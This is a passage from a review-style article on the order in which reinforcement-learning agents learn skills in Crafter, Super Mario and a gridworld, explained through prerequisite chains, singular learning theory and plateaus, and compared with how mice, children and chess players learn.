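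One of those four was defeating a zombie, which DreamerV2 had managed in 53% of episodes in the original game after only a million steps. Zhou and Garg had changed the rules so that attacks do no damage unless the agent's weapon is strong enough to kill the creature in one hit, which made a skill with no prerequisites depend on crafting. The learners were different, and other rules had changed too (the agent never loses health, for example), but the skill went from common to absent, as we would expect from the chain argument.

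### Changing when practice is allowed

Enforcing the true prerequisite graph can also hinder training. Zhu and colleagues examined a Craftax system in which a language model wrote practice tasks and a scheduler held back each task until the agent reached a 30% success rate on its prerequisites. In five early runs, the agent never entered the mines more than 20% of the time, so the scheduler held back 27 of the 67 targets. With this scheduler and some related restrictions, agents defeated warriors in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 15.1% without them. Total reward was almost the same in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem.

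The researchers then altered three links in the graph so that practising the mine skills required only entering the floor above. In another version, they shuffled the links at random. In all six runs with an altered graph, the agents did better on four mine skills than in the benchmark, which was one of the runs with the true graph. The first version also changed another setting, but the agents did better even with the shuffled graph. An agent has to be in the mines to meet a warrior, but it can benefit from practising there long before it can reach them reliably. The scheduler treated a step that comes first in each episode as a skill the agent had to learn first, a mistake that Zhou and Garg's method avoids.

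In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) varied the strictness of prerequisites. Their toy world is a chain of levels, each with one correct action. The agent advances once it has chosen that action often enough, and until then it advances with a set probability. If this probability is zero, the agent can't leave a level until it has mastered it, while at one it advances whatever it does.

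Bharthulwar and colleagues trained PPO on many copies of this world at once. When all the copies start together and PPO updates after every short stretch of play, each batch covers only one part of the task. For example, with episodes of 100 steps and an update every 10, the opening comes up again only after nine other batches, and the agent may have forgotten what it learned there. Under these conditions, PPO did best with strict gates and worse as the gates softened. They think strict gates act as a curriculum, since the agent has to master early skills before it reaches later levels.

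With the copies staggered so that each batch covered the whole task, PPO did well however strict the gates were. Strict prerequisites therefore helped by compensating for a flaw in how the agent collected its data. The study reports overall performance rather than when the agent learned each level, so it doesn't show whether softer gates changed the order of learning.

### Rearranging a Super Mario level

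The first level of Super Mario Bros has a reputation for teaching players its rules in a sensible order. It starts with a single enemy on open ground and introduces large groups of enemies later. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the level on a grid, cut it into six segments and rearranged them. Every version contained all six segments, so the agent had to survive the first one before it could practise the second.

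The agent learned with a Monte Carlo method, which updates its estimates at the end of each episode from the rewards received. A run counted as failed if the agent won less than 10% of its last 500 episodes.

| Order of segments | Runs | Average win rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 94.7% | 0 |
| Ten random orders | 50 | 89.0% | 1 |
| Reversed | 10 | 48.5% | 4 |

The average for the reversed level is misleading. Four runs won less than 10% of the time, so the other six must have averaged at least 74%. Reversing the level made learning slower and less reliable, but most agents still learned it.

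The chain argument helps explain why. Suppose a new agent survives an easy segment half the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Its chance of surviving both is 0.5% in either order. But it practises the hard segment in half its episodes if the easy one comes first, and reaches the easy segment in only 1% if the hard one comes first. The Monte Carlo agent also explored less as training went on, taking random actions only 1% of the time after about 4,600 episodes. An agent that had not found a way through by then was unlikely to find one.

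The order of segments made almost no difference to a second learner, a deep Q-network (DQN), which won 76.4% of the time on the original level and 77.0% on the reversed one. Ponnock and Ho attribute this to the DQN's memory of past steps, from which it draws training examples at random, mixing early experience with late. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memory holds only 50,000 steps, enough for about 250 winning games out of the 10,000 games in training. Two other differences could also have mattered. The DQN kept a higher rate of random actions, and its network can apply what it learns in one place to another, while the Monte Carlo learner stored a separate estimate for every situation.

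### What prerequisites leave open

Different learners can acquire two skills in opposite orders when neither skill is a prerequisite for the other. In Hafner's experiments, Rainbow and PPO played the same game for the same number of steps. Rainbow defeated zombies in 39.6% of episodes and made a wooden pickaxe in 4.8%, while PPO defeated zombies in 2.0% and made the pickaxe in 21.1%.

The wooden pickaxe and the wooden sword are an even closer comparison, because they have the same depth and require the same materials. Rainbow made the sword about twice as often as the pickaxe, while DreamerV2 made the pickaxe in 59.6% of episodes and the sword in 40.2%. DreamerV2 often went on to collect stone, which requires the pickaxe. Rainbow almost never got that far, so the pickaxe gave it little advantage over the sword.

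The order can also differ between seeds of the same learner. Halfway through training, the Craftax run that was first to defeat gnome warriors had the lowest total reward of the three runs, so it must have been behind on other skills. Chance discoveries early in training or biases in the learner, such as a preference for simple policies, could produce such differences. None of these studies ranks the onsets of independent skills seed by seed. For the seven Crafter skills counted earlier, agreement between seeds well above a tau of 0.59 would show that something other than the prerequisites was keeping the order stable.

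## A gridworld: why simple policies can come before complex ones

If the order in which skills are learned comes from the learner itself, it should appear even in a task with no opponents and no skill that depends on another. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used such a task in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, training a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid.

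The mouse starts on a random square and moves up, down, left or right, staying put if it runs into the outer wall. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount rate γ for every step after the first. With γ at 0.98, reaching the cheese in ten steps earns 0.83. The mixing parameter α is the share of games in which the cheese is on a random square; in the rest, it is in the top left corner.

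A convolutional network takes the whole grid as input and outputs the probability of each move. It learns with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely if reward followed them. Each update uses 9,600 games running in parallel, and a full training run covers 5 billion steps.

### From the corner to the cheese

The rules allow the mouse to go straight to the cheese from the beginning, but most runs pass through long periods when the mouse plays poorly and its strategy barely changes.

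| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner and ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Does the same, but goes through the cheese if it is on the way |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is |

In phase 1 the mouse usually ends up in the corner, but it wastes moves by bumping into walls. From a square five rows down and five columns across from the corner, it needs about 12.5 steps on average instead of 10. In phases 2a and 2b the mouse doesn't bump into walls. These two phases differ when the mouse is directly below the cheese or directly to its right. In phase 2b it always goes straight to the cheese, while in phase 2a it may leave the direct path.

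A mouse in phase 2b still can't reach cheese below it or to its right. Counting the possible positions shows that it finds randomly placed cheese 29% of the time. When α is 0.6, it therefore finds the cheese in 57.5% of all games and walks to an empty corner in the rest.

The two settings affect which phases appear. If α is 0, the cheese is always in the corner, and the mouse learns to go there and still does so when a later test puts the cheese elsewhere. If α is 1, nothing favours the corner and the intermediate phases disappear. The discount rate, γ, determines how much reward a detour loses. The wasted steps in the example above lose about 2% of the reward when γ is 0.99 and about 7% when it is 0.97, so the agent has less incentive to leave phase 1 when γ is higher. In an earlier version of the study, some runs with α at 0.68 and γ at 0.99 skipped phase 2b.

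Elliott and colleagues dated the phases by measuring the distance between the network's move probabilities and those of each ideal policy. They counted a phase as present if this distance was below 15% of its maximum. Phases 1 and 2b differ in relatively few positions, and at thresholds above 16% the method detects phase 2b too early. Lowering the threshold to 8.5% lengthens the measured gap between phases 1 and 2b by up to 43%.

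The main comparison covers 25 seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and 23 of them went through phases 1, 2b and 3. Twelve other combinations of settings had 14 or 15 seeds each. A few runs showed a further phase, 2c, in which the mouse plays perfectly in about half of all positions.

We learn more from the fact that these phases occur than from their order. The agent earns more reward in each phase than in the one before, so if it improves steadily, it could hardly go through them in a different order. But it could have skipped the early phases, or improved gradually in all positions at once.

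### Regret and the local learning coefficient

Elliott and colleagues explain the phases as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the current one. Regret is 0 in phase 3 and about 0.37 for an ideal phase 2b policy with the settings of the main comparison.

Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely training must set the network's weights. Consider all the weight settings close to a given network whose regret is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

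$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Suppose only two weights matter, and regret rises with the square of the distance from their best values. The settings with regret below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If only one weight matters, those settings form a range whose length is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. A mouse that moves up or left regardless of the cheese needs few of its network's weights to be exact, so λ should be low.

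Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size, so the researchers estimate it. They start from a checkpoint and repeatedly change the weights using random noise, a gradient term that lowers regret, and a term that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in regret during this process, multiplied by 1,000. It is higher for a policy that depends on precise weights, because the noise raises that policy's regret more.

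### The free energy formula

The argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical learning. It concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights. After *n* trajectories, or complete games, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(−*nG*), where *G* is the setting's estimated regret.

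A group of similar policies can therefore gain probability in two ways, by having low regret or by occupying a large volume. After *n* trajectories, the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose regrets differ by less than 1/*n*. The volume of settings that close to the group's best is proportional to *n* to the power −λ. Multiplying this volume by exp(−*nG*) and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

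$$F_n\approx nG+\lambda\log n$$

Learning favors the group with the lower free energy. This formula was already known for other kinds of learning. Elliott and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it also holds for reinforcement learning, apart from smaller terms.

Now compare a simple policy with a complex one that has lower regret. Let δ*G* be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra complexity of the other. The simple policy's free energy minus that of the complex policy is

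$$n\,\delta G-\delta\lambda\log n$$

The first term grows faster than the second, so the complex policy eventually wins. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

With a difference of 10 in complexity and 0.05 in regret, the right-hand side is 200 and the switch comes at about 1,460 trajectories.

| Trajectories | Penalty for extra regret | Penalty for extra complexity | Odds |
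|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 11 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 1,460 | 73.0 | 72.9 | About even |
| 1,600 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 500 to 1 for the complex policy |

The odds depend exponentially on the difference between the penalties, so they reverse within a couple of hundred trajectories. A learner that takes in evidence steadily can therefore change its policy suddenly. An ideal Bayesian learner with limited experience can also be right to prefer the policy that earns less.

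In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in networks that learn from labelled examples. They compare learning to compressing a file into a description of a rule and a list of whatever the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule takes more space to describe, so it makes the compressed file smaller only when there is enough data for the list to shrink by more. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple features to complex ones along the same path as an ideal compressor.

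### Opposing staircases

The theory predicts that complexity rises whenever regret drops to a new level, and the results match. During training, regret falls in steps while the estimate of λ rises in steps, averaging 28.4 ± 5.7 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3. The overall size of the weights grows smoothly, so the estimate is measuring something other than weight size.

Within phases 2b and 3, λ slowly falls although the mouse's behaviour hardly changes. Elliott and colleagues think the network is learning simpler ways to produce the same policy. If so, the network is still changing after its play has stopped improving, which can't be detected from behaviour alone.

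The sizes of these estimates are less reliable than their order. In the earlier version of the study, which used different training settings, the averages were 31, 107 and 562. An estimate of 329 also means that regret rose by an average of 0.33 during the walk, which is almost as large as the difference in regret between phase 2b and perfect play. λ is defined by vanishingly small changes in regret, so this walk probably went too far from its starting point to measure λ accurately.

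A more basic worry is that the estimate of λ might simply reflect regret, since a policy that is already poor has less reward to lose when noise disturbs its weights. The researchers rejected a linear relationship between the two (p = 0.0001), but their test doesn't rule out a curved one. Better evidence comes from estimating λ using only games with the cheese in the corner, where the policies in phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate still often jumps or changes course at the transition, although it varies much more between seeds.

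Researchers also define simplicity in several ways that aren't equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. For example, *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much an agent's actions depend on its situation. By that measure, phase 1 has zero complexity because the mouse acts the same way everywhere, and the later phases have more. The claim that the simplest policy came first therefore doesn't depend entirely on λ.

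### From the theorem to actual training

The theorem is about a Bayesian learner, while the mouse's network learned by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights a little at a time. Elliott and colleagues say that how the two are related is an open question. They rely on a conjecture that each sudden change in training corresponds to a switch in the Bayesian learner's preference. With this conjecture, the theorem predicts that complexity will rise at each transition, but not when the transition will happen.

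Taken literally as a timetable, the formula fails badly. Going from phase 2b to phase 3 adds about 203 to the estimated complexity and removes 0.37 of regret, which puts the switch at about 4,600 trajectories. A single update already uses at least 9,600. According to an equation that the researchers fitted to their runs, the number of updates before the mouse moves from phase 1 to phase 2b is roughly

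$$-180+688\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

which gives about 990 updates, or more than nine million trajectories, and phase 3 comes later still.

The equation fits closely, with errors of at most 9.1%. Patience delays the transition, as expected. Each increase of 0.1 in α also delays phase 2b by about 69 updates, although Elliott and colleagues had expected a higher α to make leaving phase 1 more attractive, since the cheese is then more often away from the corner. Evidently, a policy can become more worthwhile without becoming quicker to learn.

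The scale of the reward causes another mismatch. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, every regret would be ten times as large, and the switch in the worked example would move from 1,460 trajectories to about 90. But training would probably change little, because Adam, the method that sets the size of the updates, largely cancels out the reward's scale.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this network either, because the proof requires smooth activation functions and the mouse's network uses ReLU, which isn't smooth at zero. That may not matter in practice, but the evidence that the theory describes real training comes from one small, predictable world. No one has shown that the theory explains why AlphaZero's evaluation came to depend on material before king safety.

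### Other causes of a plateau

Agents can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to simplicity. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained with PPO, the method used in hide-and-seek, can stall because each update changes its policy too much for the amount of data behind it. The policy then keeps jumping around a good solution without reaching it. Simulated robots that had stalled started learning again as soon as the researchers limited the size of the updates, and got worse when the researchers loosened that limit.

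This could be why hide-and-seek agents with small batches never reached ramp defence, although nobody has tested it. The explanation fits the mouse less well, because Beukman and colleagues' stalled agents kept changing their policies by large amounts, whereas the mouse's policy stayed nearly constant and then improved without any change to the settings.

A more likely alternative is that the mouse gets little reward to learn from. In phase 2b it almost never moves right or down, so it rarely finds cheese in those directions. If it moved down only 1% of the time, it would walk straight to cheese three squares below it once in a million attempts. The chain argument from the crafting games applies here too, except that the agent's own policy makes the steps improbable.

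Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyzed such a process mathematically for a small language-model-style network. The network has to apply a list of instructions in sequence, and it earns a reward only if the final answer is right. It can already carry out single instructions but must learn to pick the next one. Long lists give almost no useful signal at first, so the network learns short ones, which then make slightly longer ones learnable. If the training lists come in many lengths, each only a few times longer than the last, the network moves fairly quickly from one length to the next. If the gaps are large, it masters one length, stalls, and then suddenly masters the next. In both cases, it learns short lists before long ones.

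The easy problems can be necessary for learning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves for a related task that, without enough simple examples, the policy stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) also shows mathematically, in a simpler model, that sparse rewards can delay learning.

An older account adds interference between skills. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed an agent that faces two situations and must choose a different action in each. One shared weight favours the same action in both, so learning about one situation partly undoes learning about the other. If *J* is the probability of acting correctly, the agent improves in the second situation at a rate of

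$$\dot{J}_2=2a_2^2-a_1a_2,\qquad a_k=J_k(1-J_k)$$

If it is right 50% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, this rate is −0.0063, so its play in the second gets worse. Its play there starts to recover only once it has nearly mastered the first. By then it rarely tries the correct action in the second, so it learns slowly and performance levels off.

Both skills in this example are equally simple, and the agent first learns the one that has a head start. In the mouse's world, the games with cheese in the corner give the policy of moving up and left a head start in every run. Interference could therefore produce the same sequence in nearly every run without any preference for simple policies. It could also produce the same rise in complexity, since the later policies have to respond to the cheese in more positions.

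Schaul and colleagues locate plateaus near saddle points, where a small change in the right direction would still reduce regret, while the free energy argument compares local minima, where no small change would. The two accounts also make different predictions for an agent that learns from random moves instead of its own policy's. In Schaul and colleagues' model, the plateaus disappear. The free energy formula allows for experience gathered by other policies, and it would still favour simple policies early on. Elliott and colleagues trained the mouse only on its own games, so their results don't show which prediction is right.

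## People and animals learning comparable tasks

Mice also go through plateaus when they learn. Liebana and colleagues followed individual mice from their first day of learning a visual task, which makes theirs one of the few studies to record learning in animals and networks in the same way. Most comparisons with people are less direct.

### Mice that learn different rules

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel to bring a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the mouse got water half the time whatever it did. The task stayed the same throughout, so any new behaviour came from the animal's learning.

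Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. At first they ignored the pattern, and many developed a preference for one side. Later their choices began to depend on the pattern. Some mice learned to choose left for a pattern on the left and right for a pattern on the right. Others learned only one of these rules, for example choosing right when they saw a pattern on the right and left the rest of the time. These mice became about as accurate as the others, because when there was no pattern on the right, there was usually one on the left.

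A mouse's early preference predicted which rule it would learn weeks later. Mice that began by favouring the right tended to learn the rule for patterns on the right, then switched to choosing left whenever they didn't see a pattern there. The early preference probably came from chance differences in rewards and an initial inclination such as handedness. Similarly, different AlphaZero training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez that worked about equally well.

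While their accuracy was still at chance, the mice also began to respond faster when a pattern was visible. An onset based on speed would therefore come earlier than one based on accuracy.

To explain these paths, Liebana and colleagues built a network with two layers of adjustable weights that predicts the reward for each choice. A simplified version with one input and one weight per layer shows why the second layer matters. The prediction is the product of the two weights, and training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error δ and the other weight:

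$$\dot w_1=\delta\,w_2,\qquad \dot w_2=\delta\,w_1$$

The prediction then changes at a rate of δ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). If both weights are 0.1, this is 0.02δ, a fiftieth of the rate in a single-weight network. If both are zero, learning stops, although raising them together would reduce the error. The point where both are zero is a saddle point, like those Schaul and colleagues associate with plateaus.

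The full network has several saddle points, which correspond to strategies such as always favouring one side or using only one of the two rules. Learning slows near each saddle point, and those a simulation approaches early influence which ones it approaches later. Some simulations stayed near an early saddle point and never learned the task, and some mice never learned it either. A network with only one layer of adjustable weights learned both rules together and had no early plateau.

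Having two layers was not enough to produce this impressive match. A fully connected version failed to reproduce the results, and the researchers developed the successful design to fit the mice's behaviour. In five mice, they also suppressed the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in one brain region. These mice's accuracy stayed around 50%, but they still developed a side preference and became faster, so the intervention blocked the later stage of learning while largely sparing the earlier one.

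### Children, adults and agents in the same games

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 children aged 8 or older and 24 adults play a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a video explaining the buttons but were told nothing about goals or scores. The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps, using 13 seeds for each kind. Two kinds got rewards for exploring, and the third got the game's usual reward for achievements.

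The researchers scored people and agents by the same measures, which were the achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they visited. Adults did better than the exploring agents on every measure. Agents rewarded for achievements unlocked about as many per episode as adults, but agents needed over 100 times as much experience to reach similar performance. Some of this gap comes from what people already knew, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

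In every group, the variety of situations a player had met rose quickly and then levelled off, while the player's measured influence over the game rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty matters more early in exploration and control later. However, their measure of influence adds up the effects of actions over all situations and treats untried actions as having no predictable effect. It would therefore tend to rise with experience even if the player's skill stayed the same.

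An earlier study, *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020), had children explore a 3D maze freely and then look for a sweet in a maze with the same layout. In preliminary results, children who had explored least needed an average of 95 steps to find the sweet, while those who had explored most needed 66. The study also compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a hand-written procedure that follows a path to its end before going back to the last unexplored turning. Their choices matched it 89.6% of the time when exploring and 96.0% when searching, though the higher match may come from practice, because the children always searched second. Kosoy and colleagues expected most reinforcement learning agents to behave differently but had not yet tested them.

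In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then changed its appearance or controls without changing the route to the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
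|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders also all look different from one another | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks also hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
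| All the visual clues are hidden together | 20 minutes |

Prior knowledge affected the order of people's actions as well as their speed. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks, even though the rules still required the key first.

Dubey and colleagues compared people directly with an agent on a smaller game. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 key presses, and another 40 needed about 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. The agent needed about 4 million actions with either version. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects made no significant difference to the agent, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Like people, the agent relied on things that look alike behaving alike, because its convolutional network applies the same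 rule everywhere in an image.

The researchers suggest that the priors infants acquire earliest matter most in the game. Infants perceive separate objects from about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They are around 18 months or older before they can recognise individual objects quickly or tell a safe step from a cliff. But the games do not test these priors separately. The version with decoys also hides what the objects are, and the version with different-looking platforms also hides where one can walk. Both were therefore likely to be harder than the versions they build on, regardless of the order in which infants learn.

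Prior knowledge can also prevent discoveries. In another game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and ended the game without finding rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Tool use in early childhood

Infants use containers well before they can use one object to fetch another. *Putting things in and taking them out of containers* follows one child from 7 to 32 months. She put things into containers and took them out at 9 months, and began carrying things in bags between 13 and 18 months, after she had learned to walk. The evidence on stacking is even weaker. *An evaluation of early motor skills in an infant* describes two infants, one of whom later received an autism diagnosis. Neither could stack blocks at 8.5 months and both built a tower at 24 months, so they could have learned at any time in between.

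Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan (2014), in *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, gave five infants a rake and a toy that was out of reach. When there was a gap between the rake and the toy, the infants didn't start deliberately pulling the toy closer until they were between 16 and 20 months old, and the change was fairly sudden. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* reports that success in the same study rose sharply between 17 and 18 months when the toy was to the side of the rake.

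Tasks with barriers or several tools take longer to master. *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour* reviews a task in which a reward lay beyond a railing. Children had to use a short stick to pull in a longer one, then use the longer one to get the reward. No children under 2.5 years succeeded, and only 10 of 28 children between 2.5 and 4.5 did. In another study, over 75% of 3-year-olds could pull a toy closer with a rake or push one out of a tube with a stick. Only 25% to 37% succeeded when they had to rake in the stick before using it in the tube.

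Older children also have difficulty with such problems. In *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, only 16% of 5-year-olds worked out how to use two tools at once. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that children under 5 can hardly ever make a new tool, such as a hook bent from a rod, without a demonstration, and that only half of 8-year-olds can.

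Children's tool use only loosely resembles what the hide-and-seek agents learned. Children use one tool before they combine two, and seekers used ramps before they surfed on boxes, but neither order is surprising. The more interesting similarity is that mastering the parts was not enough in either case. Many 3-year-olds could use the rake and the stick separately but not together, and seekers took far longer to learn box surfing than ramp use.

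The children's ages and the agents' episode counts can't be compared on one scale. An experimenter sets the child's problem, whereas the problem in hide-and-seek changes as the opponents learn. A child also has to control a hand, while the agents can grab or lock an object with a single action. Nothing in the children's tasks corresponds to locking ramps so that an opponent can't use them.

### Chess players at different ratings

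Researchers can compare chess players at different ratings to look for an order in which people learn chess concepts. This is only an approximation because it compares different people instead of following one person's progress.

The Maia project builds networks that predict the chess moves people play, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first version, which can match a chosen level of skill. In *Maia-2* (2024), Tang, Jiao and colleagues trained a single network on 169 million online games and gave it both players' ratings as input. In about 22% of positions, its predicted move is wrong at low ratings and correct from some rating upwards, and that rating is a kind of onset. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, for example, the network found the mate when the rating was set to 1500 or above.

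*Playing Dumb* groups positions of this kind by the concept that the best move deals with, such as a threat to a piece. For 71 concepts, the average onset was at a rating of around 1400 to 1500, and the standard deviation across concepts was only about 50 points. People may acquire these concepts at about the same stage, as AlphaZero's network acquired many of its concepts in a short period. But the method could hide an order, because the researchers chose positions that the study's network got wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest, which tends to pull the averages together. Also, 128 of the 172 concepts they started with come from applying the same two questions to each square of the board.

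The network's weak play is also a poor guide to what weak players know. Probes detected the 172 concepts with about 96% accuracy, and the rating setting made almost no difference. When the researchers retrained only the network's output layer, its accuracy in finding the best move at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network's earlier layers already contained the information needed for the better move, whereas a human beginner may not have noticed the threat at all. Tang and colleagues' probes detected the overall evaluation of a position better at higher settings, but detected the chance to capture a queen equally well at all settings. This looks like an order from simple to complex in the network's representations, but people may not learn in that order.

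These models also miss many human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. According to *Otter* (2026), all such models predict too few blunders because any particular blunder is rare. They could therefore make weak players seem more competent than they are.

Evidence about king safety is limited. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) examined where advice on a move would help players most. A weak enemy king was strongly associated with the positions where low-rated players needed help, but not with those where high-rated players did. Weaker players may have trouble finishing an attack on the king. This fits with AlphaZero learning king safety after material, but the finding is preliminary and does not show when players learned the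 value of the pieces.

Teaching further complicates the comparison because it can change the order in which people learn concepts. Weeramantry, in *Teaching Chess Basics*, recommends that less experienced players look only at piece value and king safety. A student who follows this advice considers both from the start, even if they would have discovered one before the other alone. *Intuition in chess* notes that manuals list criteria such as king safety, material and mobility, but that highly skilled players very rarely evaluate positions by going through such a list. A player's explicit knowledge may therefore develop in a different order from the judgement behind their moves.

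Chess players' knowledge of openings grows gradually at higher ratings. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, players rated about 1720 followed known openings for an average of 14.3 half-moves, and players rated about 2290 for 18.0. The standard deviation within each group was about six half-moves, so the groups overlap considerably. AlphaZero acquired familiar openings in a burst after it had largely learned piece values. The study can't show whether people do the same, because its players must have learned piece values long before.

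*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found common positions in which higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. A skill measured in such a position would seem to disappear as players improved.

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) applied one measure of strategic tension to engines and people, and found that tension rose with strength but that engines still played differently from people of equivalent skill. The engine's strength varied with its search depth, not its training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* compares the use of deeper layers at higher skill settings to how people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. However, layers are steps in a calculation and need not correspond to moves ahead.

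### How much could the orders have in common?

A useful test of recapitulation must apply the same measure to the agents and to the people or animals, and record when each skill appeared. Few of these studies do both.

| Comparison | Same measure? | Order of learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and networks, Liebana and colleagues | Yes, choices in the same task | Yes |
| People and agents in Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues | Yes, achievements and map coverage | Total progress over time, without a ranking of skills |
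| People and agents in a platform game, Dubey and colleagues | Yes in the small game, number of actions | No |
| Children and a search procedure, Kosoy and colleagues | Yes, choices in a maze | No, the procedure does not learn |
| Chess players and engines | Yes, strategic tension | No, ratings and search depths only |
| Chess players and AlphaZero's concepts | No | Dated only for AlphaZero |
| Children's tool use and hide-and-seek | No | Separate records with different tasks |

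The case for recapitulation is based on what a task requires of any learner. Neither a person nor an agent can place a table in Crafter without wood, and a chess player who doesn't know what the pieces are worth can't judge whether a sacrifice is worthwhile. People and agents could therefore learn these things in the same order even if they learn in completely different ways. The mice suggest a further similarity, since both they and the network tended to ignore the pattern before they learned to use it. The task didn't require this, although the network was designed partly in response to the mice.

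People and agents probably differ in the order they learn things when a task allows several orders. People recognise a key before they have touched one, and a teacher can introduce king safety in the first lesson. An infant may understand what a bag is for before they can walk around with it. Memory also matters. Many of Dubey and colleagues' players said they could finish the hardest version of the game only by memorising it, while the agent on the smaller game could adjust its weights over millions of actions.

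Crafter could provide a better test, because Lidayan and colleagues recorded every action and have released the human data. Researchers could rank achievements by when each player first unlocked them, then check whether people's order matches the agents' order more closely than the prerequisites alone would produce. They would need to separate out players who already knew Minecraft's recipes, which would leave about 6 of the 26 children and 11 of the 24 adults.
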